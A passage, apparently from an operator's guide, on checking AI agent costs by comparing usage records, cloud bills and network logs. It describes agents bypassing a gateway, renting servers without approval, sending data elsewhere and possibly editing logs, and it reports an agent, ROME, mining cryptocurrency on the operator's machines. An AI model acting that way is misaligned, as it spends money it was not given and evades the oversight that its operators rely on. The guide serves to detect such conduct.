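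| Record | Compare it with | What a mismatch may mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model provider's usage record | The gateway's log | Requests are bypassing the gateway |
| The cloud bill | The list of approved resources | Someone, or an agent, rented a server without approval or left one running |
| Network logs | The destinations the task needs | The agent is using an outside service or sending data elsewhere |

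Tokens and server-hours are easier to match than dollar amounts, which also reflect discounts. Each credential should be compared separately, because Opus 5's 15 unmetered requests cost six cents, too little to notice in a monthly total. Timing also matters because Google Cloud enforces its caps using quick estimates, while actual costs usually take up to a day to appear and sometimes longer.

The operator also needs a list of every way the organisation can incur charges, including those that are easy to miss. For example, according to Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise consumption guide*, the organisation pays when Claude works in a shared Slack channel, so limits on individual users and groups don't apply. The operator needs to set a separate limit for this work.

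If an agent misuses machines that the operator already pays for, as ROME did when it mined cryptocurrency, the bill may look normal. Operators who run agents on their own hardware should therefore compare processor use with the jobs scheduled on each machine, and keep the network logs where the agents can't edit them.
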